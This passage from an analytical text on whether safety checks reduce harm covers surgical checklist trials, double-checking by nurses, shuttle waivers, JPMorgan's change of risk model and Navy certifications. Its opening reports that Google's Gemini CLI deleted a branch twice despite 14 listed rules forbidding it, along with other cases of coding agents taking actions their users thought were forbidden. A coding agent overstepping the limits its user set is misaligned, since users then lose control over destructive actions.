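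A rule can be listed as active without being enforced, so it needs to be tested. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a developer who wrote rules to stop Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work within a software project. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent then deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault and found that the software had loaded the rules but did not apply them to this type of command. The developer recovered the branch from a remote copy.

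Yan reconstructed 30 public reports in which a coding agent did something its user had thought impossible or forbidden. In three, the user had understood the control correctly, but it failed. In 17, the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered. Yan selected the reports for their detail, so these counts don't show how common either problem is. None of the 30 users described noticing the problem before the action began, and 16 noticed only after the damage was done. The developer with the 14 rules could have found the fault beforehand by asking the agent to delete a branch nobody needed.

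## Whether harm falls when the check is done

Planted errors show whether a check catches faults, but catching them is useful only if fewer people get hurt as a result. The most direct evidence is a comparison of how often harm occurs with and without the check:

reduction in harm = 1 − (harm rate with the check ÷ harm rate without it)

If a warehouse has ten truck injuries a year without inspections and six with them, the reduction is 40 percent. Measuring this reduction comes closer to the removal test than any other measure. A true reduction near zero means the check is ceremonial, though it doesn't show whether people skip the check, stop paying attention, override its flags or look for the wrong thing. It is hard to find cases without the check that otherwise resemble the cases with it. Surgeons have argued about such comparisons for years because large studies of surgical checklists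 have reached conflicting results.

### Eight hospitals and a province

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's checklist with 3,955 treated afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and major complications from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. At the four hospitals in rich countries, complications fell from 10.3 to 7.1 percent, but the change in deaths, from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, could have been due to chance.

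The study had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so anything else that changed during the same months could have contributed to the improvement. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this problem. The improvement remained after they adjusted for whether a researcher had been in the operating room, which makes it less likely that staff improved only because someone was watching.

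Results from individual hospitals give a mixed picture of how the checklist might have worked. At one, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent, as one would expect if the checklist changed what staff did. At another, 94 percent of patients were already getting all the safety steps that the researchers tracked, and this figure did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The checklist may have improved how the team communicated, which the researchers didn't measure, or something else may have been responsible.

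Ontario required its hospitals to report how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported 98 percent compliance. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before adoption with a similar number afterward, at 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

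The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape thought the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because "it was not actually used", according to an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* He argued that people filling in a compulsory form will tick every box. Gaps between recorded and observed compliance at other hospitals make his explanation plausible, but Urbach's study included no observation of operations.

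Some arithmetic shows how rarely teams must have used the checklist if Leape's explanation is the whole story:

expected reduction = share of operations with real use × reduction when teams really use it

In the eight hospitals, complications fell by 36 percent. In Ontario, the confidence interval allows a reduction of at most about 10 percent. If the checklist worked as well in Ontario whenever teams really used it, they used it in no more than about 28 percent of operations. The same calculation for deaths gives at most 43 percent. Real use could have been that low, but the calculation assumes that the results from the eight hospitals are accurate. If the checklist actually reduces complications by only 5 percent, teams in Ontario could have used it properly in every operation and still had results like these.

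### Other explanations for Ontario

Atul Gawande, whose team helped develop the checklist, objected that the Ontario study was too small and that a fifth of its operations were eye procedures, which hardly anyone dies from (*When checklists work and when they don’t*, 2014). The eye operations barely affect the percentage reduction in deaths, because they lower the death rate by about the same proportion before and after hospitals adopted the checklist. Gawande is right that the study couldn't distinguish a 9 percent fall in deaths from no fall, but it was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths or a one-third drop in complications.

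Ontario's patients may already have been at too low a risk for the checklist to help much. AHRQ PSNet (2014), a US government site that summarizes patient-safety research, notes that Ontario's rates of death and complications before the checklist were similar to the rates in earlier studies after the checklist was introduced. The rich-country hospitals in the 2009 study did reduce their complications, but from a starting rate more than twice Ontario's. Part of that difference may come from which operations and complications each study counted. If low risk explains Ontario's result, the checklist could be nearly ceremonial for routine operations even when teams use it perfectly, and still protect patients in dangerous ones.

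The follow-up may also have been too short. Urbach and colleagues measured outcomes over three months, starting three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. Gawande points to a program in US veterans' hospitals where deaths began to fall only after three months and then kept falling for a year. Scotland introduced the checklist over several years, with local support at each hospital. Deaths after surgery there fell by 36.6 percent in relative terms, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of such studies. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the rollout, 0.069 during it and 0.019 afterward. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement. The checklist was part of a wider safety program, however, so it can't be credited with the whole decline.

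A slow start is hard to distinguish from Leape's explanation, because a team that needs a year to learn to use a checklist may fill it in as paperwork until then. Complications should have fallen later if teams were still learning, and stayed flat if surgeons never took the checklist seriously. Measuring complications again after two or three years, with observers in a sample of operating rooms, could have separated these possibilities. Without that evidence, ceremonial use is a likely contributor to the Ontario result but not an established cause. The result does show that a hospital can't infer a large benefit from 98 percent recorded compliance.

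### Which teams complete the whole checklist

Another approach is to compare operations within the same hospitals by how much of the checklist the team completed. *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* (Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues, 2016) did this for 6,714 patients at five English hospitals, where the checklist was already compulsory.

| Parts of the checklist completed | Patients | Complications | Deaths |
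|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 16.9% | 1.4% |
| One | 270 | 15.2% | 0.4% |
| Two | 2,052 | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 4,172 | 9.7% | 1.0% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of complications were 43 percent lower when all three parts were completed than when none were (odds ratio 0.57, 95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.87). Completing only one or two parts had no statistically significant effect, and the study found no link between completion and deaths.

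Another possible explanation for Mayer and colleagues' result is that easier cases get more complete checklists, but the differences they measured between cases explain almost none of it. In an emergency, a team has less time for forms, and the patient is more likely to do badly anyway. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a neurosurgical center in Nepal, found that teams had not filled in the checklist for 38 percent of emergency operations. But when Mayer and colleagues adjusted for each patient's age, health and type of operation, the odds ratio moved only from 0.59 to 0.57.

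The researchers could not measure how careful each team was, and they acknowledge that completing the checklist may partly reflect existing attitudes to safety. When a team completed only two of the three parts, the missing part was nearly always the sign-out, which comes too late to prevent most surgical mistakes. Yet patients whose teams also completed the sign-out had a complication rate nearly four percentage points lower. Perhaps teams that stay for the sign-out are more careful throughout. A team might also skip the sign-out because the operation has gone badly, in which case the complication caused the incomplete checklist.

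Urbach and Justin Dimick's main objection in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate with Alex Haynes and Gawande, is selection, because hospitals and teams that finish voluntary training programs differ from the others in many ways. In South Carolina, introducing checklists had no effect on deaths statewide, but deaths fell by 22 percent in hospitals that completed such a program. Haynes and Gawande do not dispute that the studies may select for teams capable of improving, but reply that even motivated teams need a tool.

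The largest international comparison has the same weakness. *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (2018) covers 44,814 patients at 497 hospitals in 27 countries. Patients whose teams used a checklist had about half the odds of dying (odds ratio 0.49) but were about as likely to have complications (1.02), roughly the reverse of the English result. If the checklist saved lives by preventing complications, we would expect fewer complications too. Hospitals that are better at treating complications could produce this pattern with or without a checklist, and the paper warns that the difference may simply reflect better care.

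### Introducing a check in stages

Researchers can avoid these selection problems by assigning the check at random. One hospital in India randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications decreased, but the total complication rate did not, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies. A surgeon who uses the checklist with some patients may follow the same steps from memory with patients assigned to go without it, which would make the checklist look less effective than it is.

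A stepped wedge trial reduces this problem by introducing the check to whole departments at different times. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), used this design for five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. They first recorded outcomes for three months before any of the specialties used the checklist, so none had to give up a check it already had. They then drew lots for the order in which the specialties would start, with three to four weeks between starts. During the rollout, a change that affected everyone, such as a winter wave of infections, would show up both in specialties that had the checklist and in those still waiting for it, so analysts could separate it from the effect of the checklist.

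Complications fell from 19.9 percent before the checklist to 11.5 percent in operations where teams completed it. Across all operations after its introduction, the rate was 12.4 percent. This figure is fairer because excluding teams that did not complete the checklist brings back the selection problem that randomization was meant to remove. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, which could have been due to chance.

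The two complication rates imply that, after the checklist was introduced, about 15 percent of operations without a full checklist led to complications. That is also well below 19.9 percent, so either partial use helped or something besides the checklist changed. The mix of operations did change. Orthopedic surgery, which had relatively few complications, grew from 33 to 55 percent of the total. Adjusting for such differences did not weaken the result, but the adjusted analysis left out the operations without a full checklist. Drawing lots among only five specialties also may not balance the differences between them. The trial is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

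An organization that already requires a check can still test an improvement to it by introducing the change in one department at a time. In *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, researchers added further checklists to three departments in turn at a large hospital in western Norway where the WHO checklist was already compulsory. A hospital could introduce trained observers or a shorter form in the same way.

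### A second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. The second nurse is supposed to verify the drug and dose independently. If each nurse catches a share s of the errors, and one nurse's misses are unrelated to the other's, then

share caught by two nurses = 1 − (1 − s)²

Two nurses who each catch two thirds of the errors would together catch 89 percent if they checked independently. They would catch fewer in what researchers call a primed check, where the first nurse announces the answer ("five milligrams, right?") and the second merely agrees.

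In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these independently (1.0 percent) and gave 3,296 a primed check (92.5 percent). The other 231 got an incomplete check or none. An auditor counting double-checks would have found more than 93 percent compliance.

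The required double-checks had no statistically significant link to fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.65 to 1.21). Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which double-checking was optional, and those doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). People may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to do, or the nurses who chose to do it may have been more careful.

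The two intervals overlap so much that the study doesn't show that optional checks work better than required ones. It also doesn't show that the required checks were useless, because the comparison group was small (only 231 doses lacked a full check) and the interval is still consistent with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. The time the checks took is much clearer, at an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

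A randomized simulation published in 2026 tested the effect of a truly independent second check. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, preparing and giving drugs in scenarios with planted errors. In one part of each session a single nurse checked the drugs, and in the other two nurses checked them separately. Single nurses caught 66.3 percent of the errors and pairs caught 77.7 percent.

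The improvement is real but only about half of what the formula predicts. One reason may be that an error subtle enough to fool one nurse often fools the next. Some nurses also seem to have relied on their partners. Those with less than five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Pairing raised detection from 63.2 to 82.5 percent among experienced nurses. Among the less experienced, detection fell from 73.0 to 67.0 percent, a difference that could be chance. The simulation contained about one error for every two doses, far more than occur on a ward, and it measured errors caught, not harm to patients.

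### Suspending a check

The required double-check is a good candidate for a trial suspension, in which an organization stops a check for a fixed period, or in randomly chosen units, and compares results. A hospital in Victoria, Australia, tried something similar for seven months by having one nurse check drugs that had previously required two nurses, including chemotherapy and high doses of potassium chloride. Staff reported four errors, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, according to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*.

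Those numbers are far too small to show that single checks are safe. If the nurses gave a similar number of doses in both years, the counts are compatible with anything from an 84 percent drop in errors to nearly four times as many. Relying on reports is also a problem because the second nurse may be the one who notices and reports an error, so removing her can reduce reports while errors rise. A trial suspension needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the suspended check, such as the independent observation that Westbrook and colleagues used.

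Haugen and colleagues note that staggered introduction suits cases where people expect a check to do more good than harm, which would make withdrawing it unethical. A suspension is easier to justify when other safeguards remain in place and earlier evidence suggests the check does little. The organizers should decide beforehand how many errors would end the trial. The trial should run long enough for habits to settle, since staff may take extra care in the first weeks after losing a backup.

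With software, an organization can sometimes keep a check running without letting it block anything, and then follow the flagged cases to see how many cause trouble. This is sensible only if the damage is reversible.

### Why outcome studies fail for rare disasters

The Victorian hospital's problem gets worse as the harm gets rarer. For a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is about

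n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate of harm without the check and p₂ is the rate with it.

| Difference to detect | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Complications falling from 11% to 7%, as in the eight hospitals | 800 |
| Deaths falling from 1.5% to 0.8%, as in the eight hospitals | 3,600 |
| Deaths falling from 0.71% to 0.65%, as in Ontario | 295,000 |
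| A disaster falling from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 471,000 |
| A disaster falling from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million | 47 million |

The eight hospitals had just enough patients to detect a halving of deaths. Ontario had about a third of the operations needed to confirm the small drop recorded there. Both estimates also assume two groups of equal size, which are hard to find once a check is compulsory. Mayer and colleagues planned for 697 patients without a completed checklist, but found only 220 whose teams had completed none of it.

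For a rare harm that the check cuts in half, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 47 ÷ p₁. The study must therefore be large enough that about 47 disasters would be expected without the check and 24 with it, however rare they are. Suppose a spacecraft has a 1-in-50 chance of being lost on each flight, and engineers want to know whether a review halves that risk. They would need about 2,300 flights without the review and 2,300 with it, and would expect to lose about 70 spacecraft. Randomization or staggered introduction can make the comparison fairer, but neither reduces the number of disasters needed.

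Researchers can instead count a more common event that sometimes leads to the disaster, such as wrong doses rather than deaths. This works only if preventing the common event also prevents the rare one, which should not be assumed, because deaths and complications did not change together in the international checklist study.

An organization learns very little from dropping a check and seeing no accident for a while. The pilots in the Bedford crash had made about 170 safe takeoffs in nine months without completing their flight-control check. By the rule of 3 ÷ n from the planted-error tests, that record could rule out only a risk above about 1.8 percent per takeoff, which for an airline would mean crashing about one flight in 57.

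## Waivers, repeated exceptions and moved limits

Organizations with too few disasters for useful statistics usually have plenty of exceptions, and they write many of them down. A waiver is a documented override that normally records the date, the reason and the name of whoever accepted the fault, so an investigator can follow one fault through months of decisions. Waivers are therefore a good place to look for a check that correctly finds problems but doesn't stop anyone from going ahead.

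No rule fits every case, so a single waiver is no cause for alarm, but repeated waivers for the same fault are. After a few weeks of soft brakes in the invented warehouse, the driver marks the fault, the supervisor signs, and neither expects anything else to happen.

### What to count

Suppose the warehouse issued 60 one-day waivers last year, covering only 15 separate faults. Mechanics repaired six of the faults. The manager closed five more by changing the rule, typically 12 days after a driver first reported the fault. Four are still open, and the oldest got its first waiver 140 days ago.

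| Measure | Calculation | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers in force | Permissions valid today | 4 |
| Age | Today's date − date of the first waiver for the same fault | 140 days for the oldest |
| Repeat share | (waivers issued − separate faults) ÷ waivers issued | 45 ÷ 60 = 75% |
| Repair share | Faults closed by a repair ÷ all faults closed | 6 ÷ 11 = 55% |
| Time from breach to change | Date the limit changed − date of the first breach | 12 days |

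A waiver's age has to run from the first waiver for the same fault, because counting from the latest one would mean that no waiver in this warehouse was ever more than a day old. A high share of repeat waivers can be innocent, since a truck waiting for a part on order may need a new permission every day. Changing a rule can also be right if the rule was too strict, but it looks worse when the change comes soon after a breach and nobody had complained about the rule before.

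The number in force depends on how long waivers last as well as on how many people grant:

waivers in force ≈ waivers granted per month × average months each one lasts

A factory that grants ten waivers a month, each lasting three months, will have about 30 in force. If the number rises to 60 while managers still grant ten a month, they are leaving faults open twice as long.

### The seals on the shuttle's boosters

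The space shuttle's two booster rockets had joints sealed against hot gas by a primary O-ring and a secondary one behind it. After a flight in April 1985, an inspection of one booster's nozzle joint showed that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum engineers had calculated, and had begun to erode the secondary ring.

On July 10, 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by placing a "launch constraint" on later flights, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986. Under Marshall's written guidelines, a problem this serious constrained launches until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights.

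At a hearing of the Presidential Commission in May 1986, Mulloy defended the first waiver and objected to the suggestion that he had simply dismissed the problem by signing it. He said that rings had survived 0.125 inches of erosion in tests, that a mathematical model predicted the secondary ring would lose at most 0.075 inches, and that it had lost only 0.032 inches on the April flight.

But the argument for flying had changed since the early flights. The joint's designers expected no erosion at all. By March 1984, the argument was that the primary ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in a laboratory, which left a margin of about 5 percent. After July 1985, it was that the secondary ring would hold even if the primary one failed. Each new argument accepted damage that the previous one had ruled out. The physicist Richard Feynman, a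 member of the commission, pointed out that the erosion model fitted its data so loosely that the true erosion could be twice what it predicted. If that applied to the secondary ring, it could lose 0.150 inches in the worst case, more than the rings had survived in tests.

The main compensating measure was a stronger leak test. Putty in the joint could hide a leaking primary ring when technicians tested it at 100 pounds per square inch, so they raised the pressure to 200. The higher pressure reliably blew through the putty, which was there to shield the rings from hot gas. According to an August 1985 briefing for NASA headquarters, all the erosion had occurred where gas passed through holes in the putty, and leak tests could create such holes. The stronger test, which was meant to justify the waivers, may therefore have made erosion more likely. The fourth and fifth flights under waiver both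 came back with eroded O-rings in the nozzle joint.

People also disagreed about what a launch constraint required. Mulloy told the commission that it meant he had to present the latest data at the flight readiness review, the series of meetings that certified a shuttle for launch. Brian Russell, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters' motors, thought it meant no launch could proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control. He hadn't realized this problem had a formal constraint, although his company's letters cited the record that contained it.

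NASA's rules required project managers to report launch constraints to the shuttle program's management. But the Presidential Commission found that Jesse Moore, who chaired the final readiness review, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole program, did not know about the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's last flight. Headquarters did know about the erosion. The August briefing had described it in detail and recommended continuing to fly, but the commission thought the information alone should have led to corrective action before the next flight.

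A clerical error then removed the constraint. In December 1985, Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems closed, especially those open for six months or more. Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the commission's chairman asked Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy rejected the request, but the staff who ran the tracking system had already started processing it, and they marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986. Challenger broke up five days later. Mulloy had signed no waiver for that flight because the records listed no constraint. Anyone tracking the number or age of open problems would have seen an improvement that month.

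This accident of record-keeping allows something close to a removal test. When the chairman asked, Mulloy said an open constraint would not have changed his response the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers objected to flying in the cold. Someone else might have reacted to an open constraint, but Mulloy, who had the authority to enforce it, didn't think its absence mattered.

NASA needed to do more than enforce this constraint, which concerned the nozzle joint. Challenger's leak began in a field joint, where two segments of the booster met. NASA had been tracking erosion in the field joints since February 1984, but that record listed no launch constraint. On a plain reading of Marshall's guidelines, it should have listed one, because NASA had put the field joint in its most critical category.

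The field joint did have an older waiver, issued in March 1983, which exempted it from NASA's normal requirement that a design survive the failure of one part. The Presidential Commission found that the program manager had approved the reclassification on which the waiver was based after a telephone call with Mulloy, without convening the board responsible for such changes. Some of the organizations concerned had agreed in writing.

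### Whether the waivers broke NASA's rules

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains why she came to reject the view that managers had cheated. She had chosen the Challenger launch as an example of misconduct and closely studied the three most controversial apparent violations, but all three turned out to follow NASA's procedures. By her account, a launch constraint gave an item an extra review but did not stop flights, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place. She argues that members of the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore".

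The words "acceptable risk" on the O-ring charts shocked Feynman. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. They were there because NASA had decided before the first flight that engineers must judge whether the risks they couldn't eliminate were acceptable. In Vaughan's account of how the deviance became normal, the first decision to accept O-ring damage set a numerical standard, and a successful flight made that standard a precedent. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had written many of the earlier analyses.

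Vaughan's evidence about motives is persuasive, but she goes too far if she means every step complied with the rules. Not telling Aldrich about the constraint broke a written requirement. Marshall's guidelines also called for a reason to believe the problem would not occur on the next flight, but Mulloy testified that NASA flew with an "acknowledged chance" that it would.

She attributes the missing information to the structure of the reviews, not to concealment. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top review, the material had shrunk to two pages, covered in ten minutes. The commission documented a clear case from February 1985, when an 18-page analysis that raised low temperature as a concern became a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

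If Vaughan is mostly right, an auditor who checked each waiver against the procedure would probably have approved all six, because each had a review, a technical argument and an authorized signature. The auditor would have had to compare the waivers with each other to see that the same fault kept recurring without a redesign and that the amount of damage considered acceptable had grown.

The number of waivers is weak evidence by itself. A review that refused 39 percent of requests would still have about a 5 percent chance of approving six in a row, assuming independent decisions. A more useful test is to ask the approver in advance what finding would lead to a refusal, and write down the answer. In March 1984, a natural answer would have been erosion beyond the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches. The nozzle ring from the April 1985 flight eroded well beyond that. If the limit had been written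 down as grounds for refusal, Mulloy would have had to explain why he was replacing it.

Routine exceptions can also reduce the number of flags. The commission criticized NASA for tracking only anomalies outside its previous flight experience. Every flight with accepted damage widened that experience, so similar damage on the next flight was less likely to count as an anomaly. The erosion on the fourth flight under waiver never came up at the top-level review for the fifth. An analyst who saw fewer flags and fewer overrides might have concluded that the seals were improving.

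### Columbia's waivers

A second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in *Report Volume I* (2003) that 4,222 of the 5,396 entries on NASA's list of critical items were in the most serious categories, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Of those 4,222, 3,233 (77 percent) had waivers. More than 36 percent of these waivers, or at least 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years.

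The total number of waivers is less damning than it looks, because NASA granted one whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, and some parts of a spacecraft can't have a backup. Such a waiver may reasonably last as long as the vehicle does. The lack of review is harder to defend, because parts age and missions change, so a reason that was good in 1990 may no longer hold. The board took the lack of review as a sign that NASA was not actively monitoring changes in risk.

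The board cites a 1988 study that found NASA had few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting waivers. The justifications seemed written to show that the existing design was safe, and sometimes ignored significant evidence that it wasn't. Managers also had trouble finding out what they had accepted, because only the most expert users could search the waiver section of NASA's database effectively.

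After the accident, NASA reviewed all its shuttle safety waivers and cut them from nearly 6,000 to about 500, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005). Many of the deleted waivers concerned parts that no longer flew or that engineers had since redesigned. Others were duplicates, because a single type of problem could generate hundreds of waivers. Wayne Hale, the shuttle program's deputy manager, said the shorter list would keep managers focused on the real problems.

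That is a real benefit, but deleting an obsolete waiver doesn't fix a fault. A fall of more than 90 percent in waivers in force therefore doesn't mean that the shuttle carried 90 percent less accepted risk. To estimate the change in risk, NASA would have had to report how many waivers it closed because someone had fixed the fault, and when. The count also depends on how waivers are defined. The newspaper Florida Today had counted 1,672 waivers for critical systems before the accident, about half the board's figure, so a trend that combined different counts would be meaningless.

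NASA had already purged its list of waivers after Challenger, and most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from that purge.

### A bank that changed its measurements

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's excess deposits, tripled a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the traders breached five kinds of risk limit and advisory meant to restrain them more than 330 times between January 1 and April 30, or about four times per working day.

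The bank's staff detected and reported the breaches, but managers largely ignored them or ended them by raising the limit. The clearest example involves value at risk, the estimated loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in 20.

| Date in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 9 | The bank's value at risk reaches $123 million, just under its $125 million limit |
| January 12 | The traders' manager writes that he hopes for approval of a new model that gives lower results |
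| January 16 | The investment office and the bank as a whole both exceed their limits |
| January 23 | Risk staff ask to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until January 31 |
| Late January | The investment office adopts the new model, which halves the portfolio's measured risk |
| May 10 | The bank withdraws the model as inaccurate |

The time from breach to requested change was seven days. The temporary increase was only 12 percent, and anyone who looked at limits alone would have seen the bank plan a return to $125 million. The new model mattered much more, because changing how people measure a risk also changes what a limit allows:

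effective limit = stated limit × (old measurement ÷ new measurement)

The investment office had its own limit of $95 million. If a new model halves the measured risk of the same holdings, that limit permits what the old model would have measured as $190 million.

Replacing a model after a breach doesn't prove evasion. Analysts had concluded that the old model overstated risk, and they were working on the new one before the breach. But in December the traders' manager had sent his superior a plan to shrink the office's risk-weighted assets, a measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. More than half of the planned reduction came from changing models. In January he told the new model's developer to keep up the pressure on the staff who had to approve it. The model turned out to need manual data entry and to contain calculation errors. The subcommittee found no significant action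 to reduce value at risk apart from changing the model.

Measures that nobody had changed showed risk increasing. The portfolio exceeded its limit for sensitivity to small movements in credit prices by 100 percent in January, by 270 percent in early February and by more than 1,000 percent in mid-April. In February, another measure indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion in a year, which staff in the investment office dismissed as "garbage". That figure's match with the eventual loss is partly luck, but a manager could still have noticed that one measure had improved sharply while the others worsened.

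NASA's top managers hadn't heard of the constraint, whereas notices of JPMorgan's bankwide breach went to its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. He told the subcommittee that he could normally decide on a higher limit in "seconds", relying on his risk staff. Reporting a breach to top management achieves little if whoever receives the report treats approval as a formality.

An organization can guard against this by running the old and new measurements side by side for a few months and keeping the old limit in force until an independent reviewer has explained the difference. This also makes sense wherever the people subject to a limit can influence how compliance is measured, including at AI developers that revise their own safety thresholds.

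### Expired certifications in the Navy

In some organizations, exceptions accumulate without anyone deciding to grant them. US Navy crews need certifications that expire, in areas such as seamanship and air warfare. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, reported that 7 percent of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by January 2015, and 37 percent by June 2017. More than two thirds of the certifications expired in June 2017, or about a quarter of all the certifications, had been out of date for at least five months.

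That summer, two destroyers based in Japan, the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain, had collisions that killed 17 sailors. The Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain lacked six of ten, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). The Navy objected to these findings. The figures show that the Navy kept sending ships to sea without the evidence of competence its own system required. They don't prove that the crews had lost their skills, or that better paperwork would have prevented either collision.

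The cause was largely the schedule. The Navy set aside 26 percent of the time of cruisers and destroyers based in the United States for training. It set aside none for ships based in Japan, which spent 67 percent of their time deployed. Their crews trained at sea or between voyages, a practice Navy personnel called "train on the margins". Yet under the Navy's manual, ships based overseas were supposed to maintain the highest readiness because they might have to carry out complex operations at any time.

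Crews based in the United States completed their certifications before deploying, with few exceptions. The same requirement therefore seems to have been a real condition of deployment in one part of the fleet and close to ceremonial in another. Any organization with several sites can make this comparison. If a missing certificate stops work at one site but not at another, that difference is more informative than either site's completion rate.

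A count of waivers alone could miss this problem entirely, because a certificate can lapse without anyone signing anything. It helps to compare the two:

unapproved exceptions = requirements currently unmet − unmet requirements covered by a valid waiver

Promises to fix a problem need the same scrutiny. In 2015 the GAO recommended a sustainable schedule for ships based overseas. The Defense Department agreed and reported that year that it had developed new schedules. In August 2017, Navy officials said the schedules for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review and not in use.

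### When a waiver is healthy

A good waiver has an expiry date, a reason, compensating measures and an owner senior enough to refuse it. A waiver for a truck with a broken horn might let it work in an empty yard, at walking speed, until Friday, because the new horn arrives on Thursday. The site manager signs it, and if the horn hasn't arrived when the waiver expires, the truck stays parked.

When a waiver expires, work should stop unless someone makes a fresh case for continuing. Otherwise the expiry date has no effect, as with the Navy's certifications, which had expiry dates although the ships kept sailing after them. Each renewal should go to a more senior person than the one before. The reason given should be specific enough for later evidence to contradict it, such as "the part arrives on Thursday" rather than "acceptable based on experience."

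JPMorgan's temporary limit would have passed a quick inspection on all four points. It had an expiry date eight days away, a written reason, a statement that the investment office was taking action to reduce the risk, and a request for the chief executive's approval. But the reason was that a more favorable model was coming, and the subcommittee found no significant reduction in the positions. Someone outside the unit therefore has to verify that the compensating measures exist and reduce the danger. On the shuttle, that would have meant checking whether the stronger leak test damaged the putty enough to expose the rings.

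Seniority also isn't enough if the owner benefits from going ahead. Mulloy could refuse a waiver, but he was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same conflict 17 years later in the shuttle program, which controlled the schedule, the budget and the waivers. The board recommended that waivers of technical requirements come only from an independent engineering authority that had its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost.

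The drawback of independence is that outsiders usually know less about the equipment. The board observed that NASA's safety staff often had to argue against people with more information and more capacity for analysis. An independent authority needs engineers who can redo the calculations, or it will sign whatever the program sends. One way to check for this is to keep the requests it refuses along with those it grants, and see whether anyone repaired the fault after a refusal or just resubmitted the request with better wording.

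## What happens to recorded objections

A waiver records who accepted a fault, but rarely who argued against accepting it. An organization's reviewers can see a danger and report it, and the organization can still launch, license or sell as it would have without them. Detecting this requires tracing each objection from the person who raised it to the person who made the decision.

### Keeping a log of dissent

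A dissent log needs one entry for every objection by a qualified reviewer, meaning someone with the training or the duty to judge the case. The entry gives the objection in the reviewer's own words, the answer and its author, the highest level of management that saw the objection before the decision, and any change that resulted. Months later, someone adds what happened. The dissent-bypass rate comes straight from these entries:

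dissent-bypass rate = objections after which the decision went ahead with neither a change nor a reasoned written answer ÷ all recorded objections

Suppose drivers and mechanics in the invented warehouse object 20 times in a year to sending out a truck. In eight cases the manager parks the truck or has it repaired. In seven she sends it out and writes down why, for example that the noise comes from a loose panel and the brakes passed a test that morning. In the other five she sends it out and writes "noted" or nothing. She has overruled 12 of the 20 objections, or 60 percent, but the dissent-bypass rate counts only the five she overruled without giving a reason, so it is 5 ÷ 20, or 25 percent.

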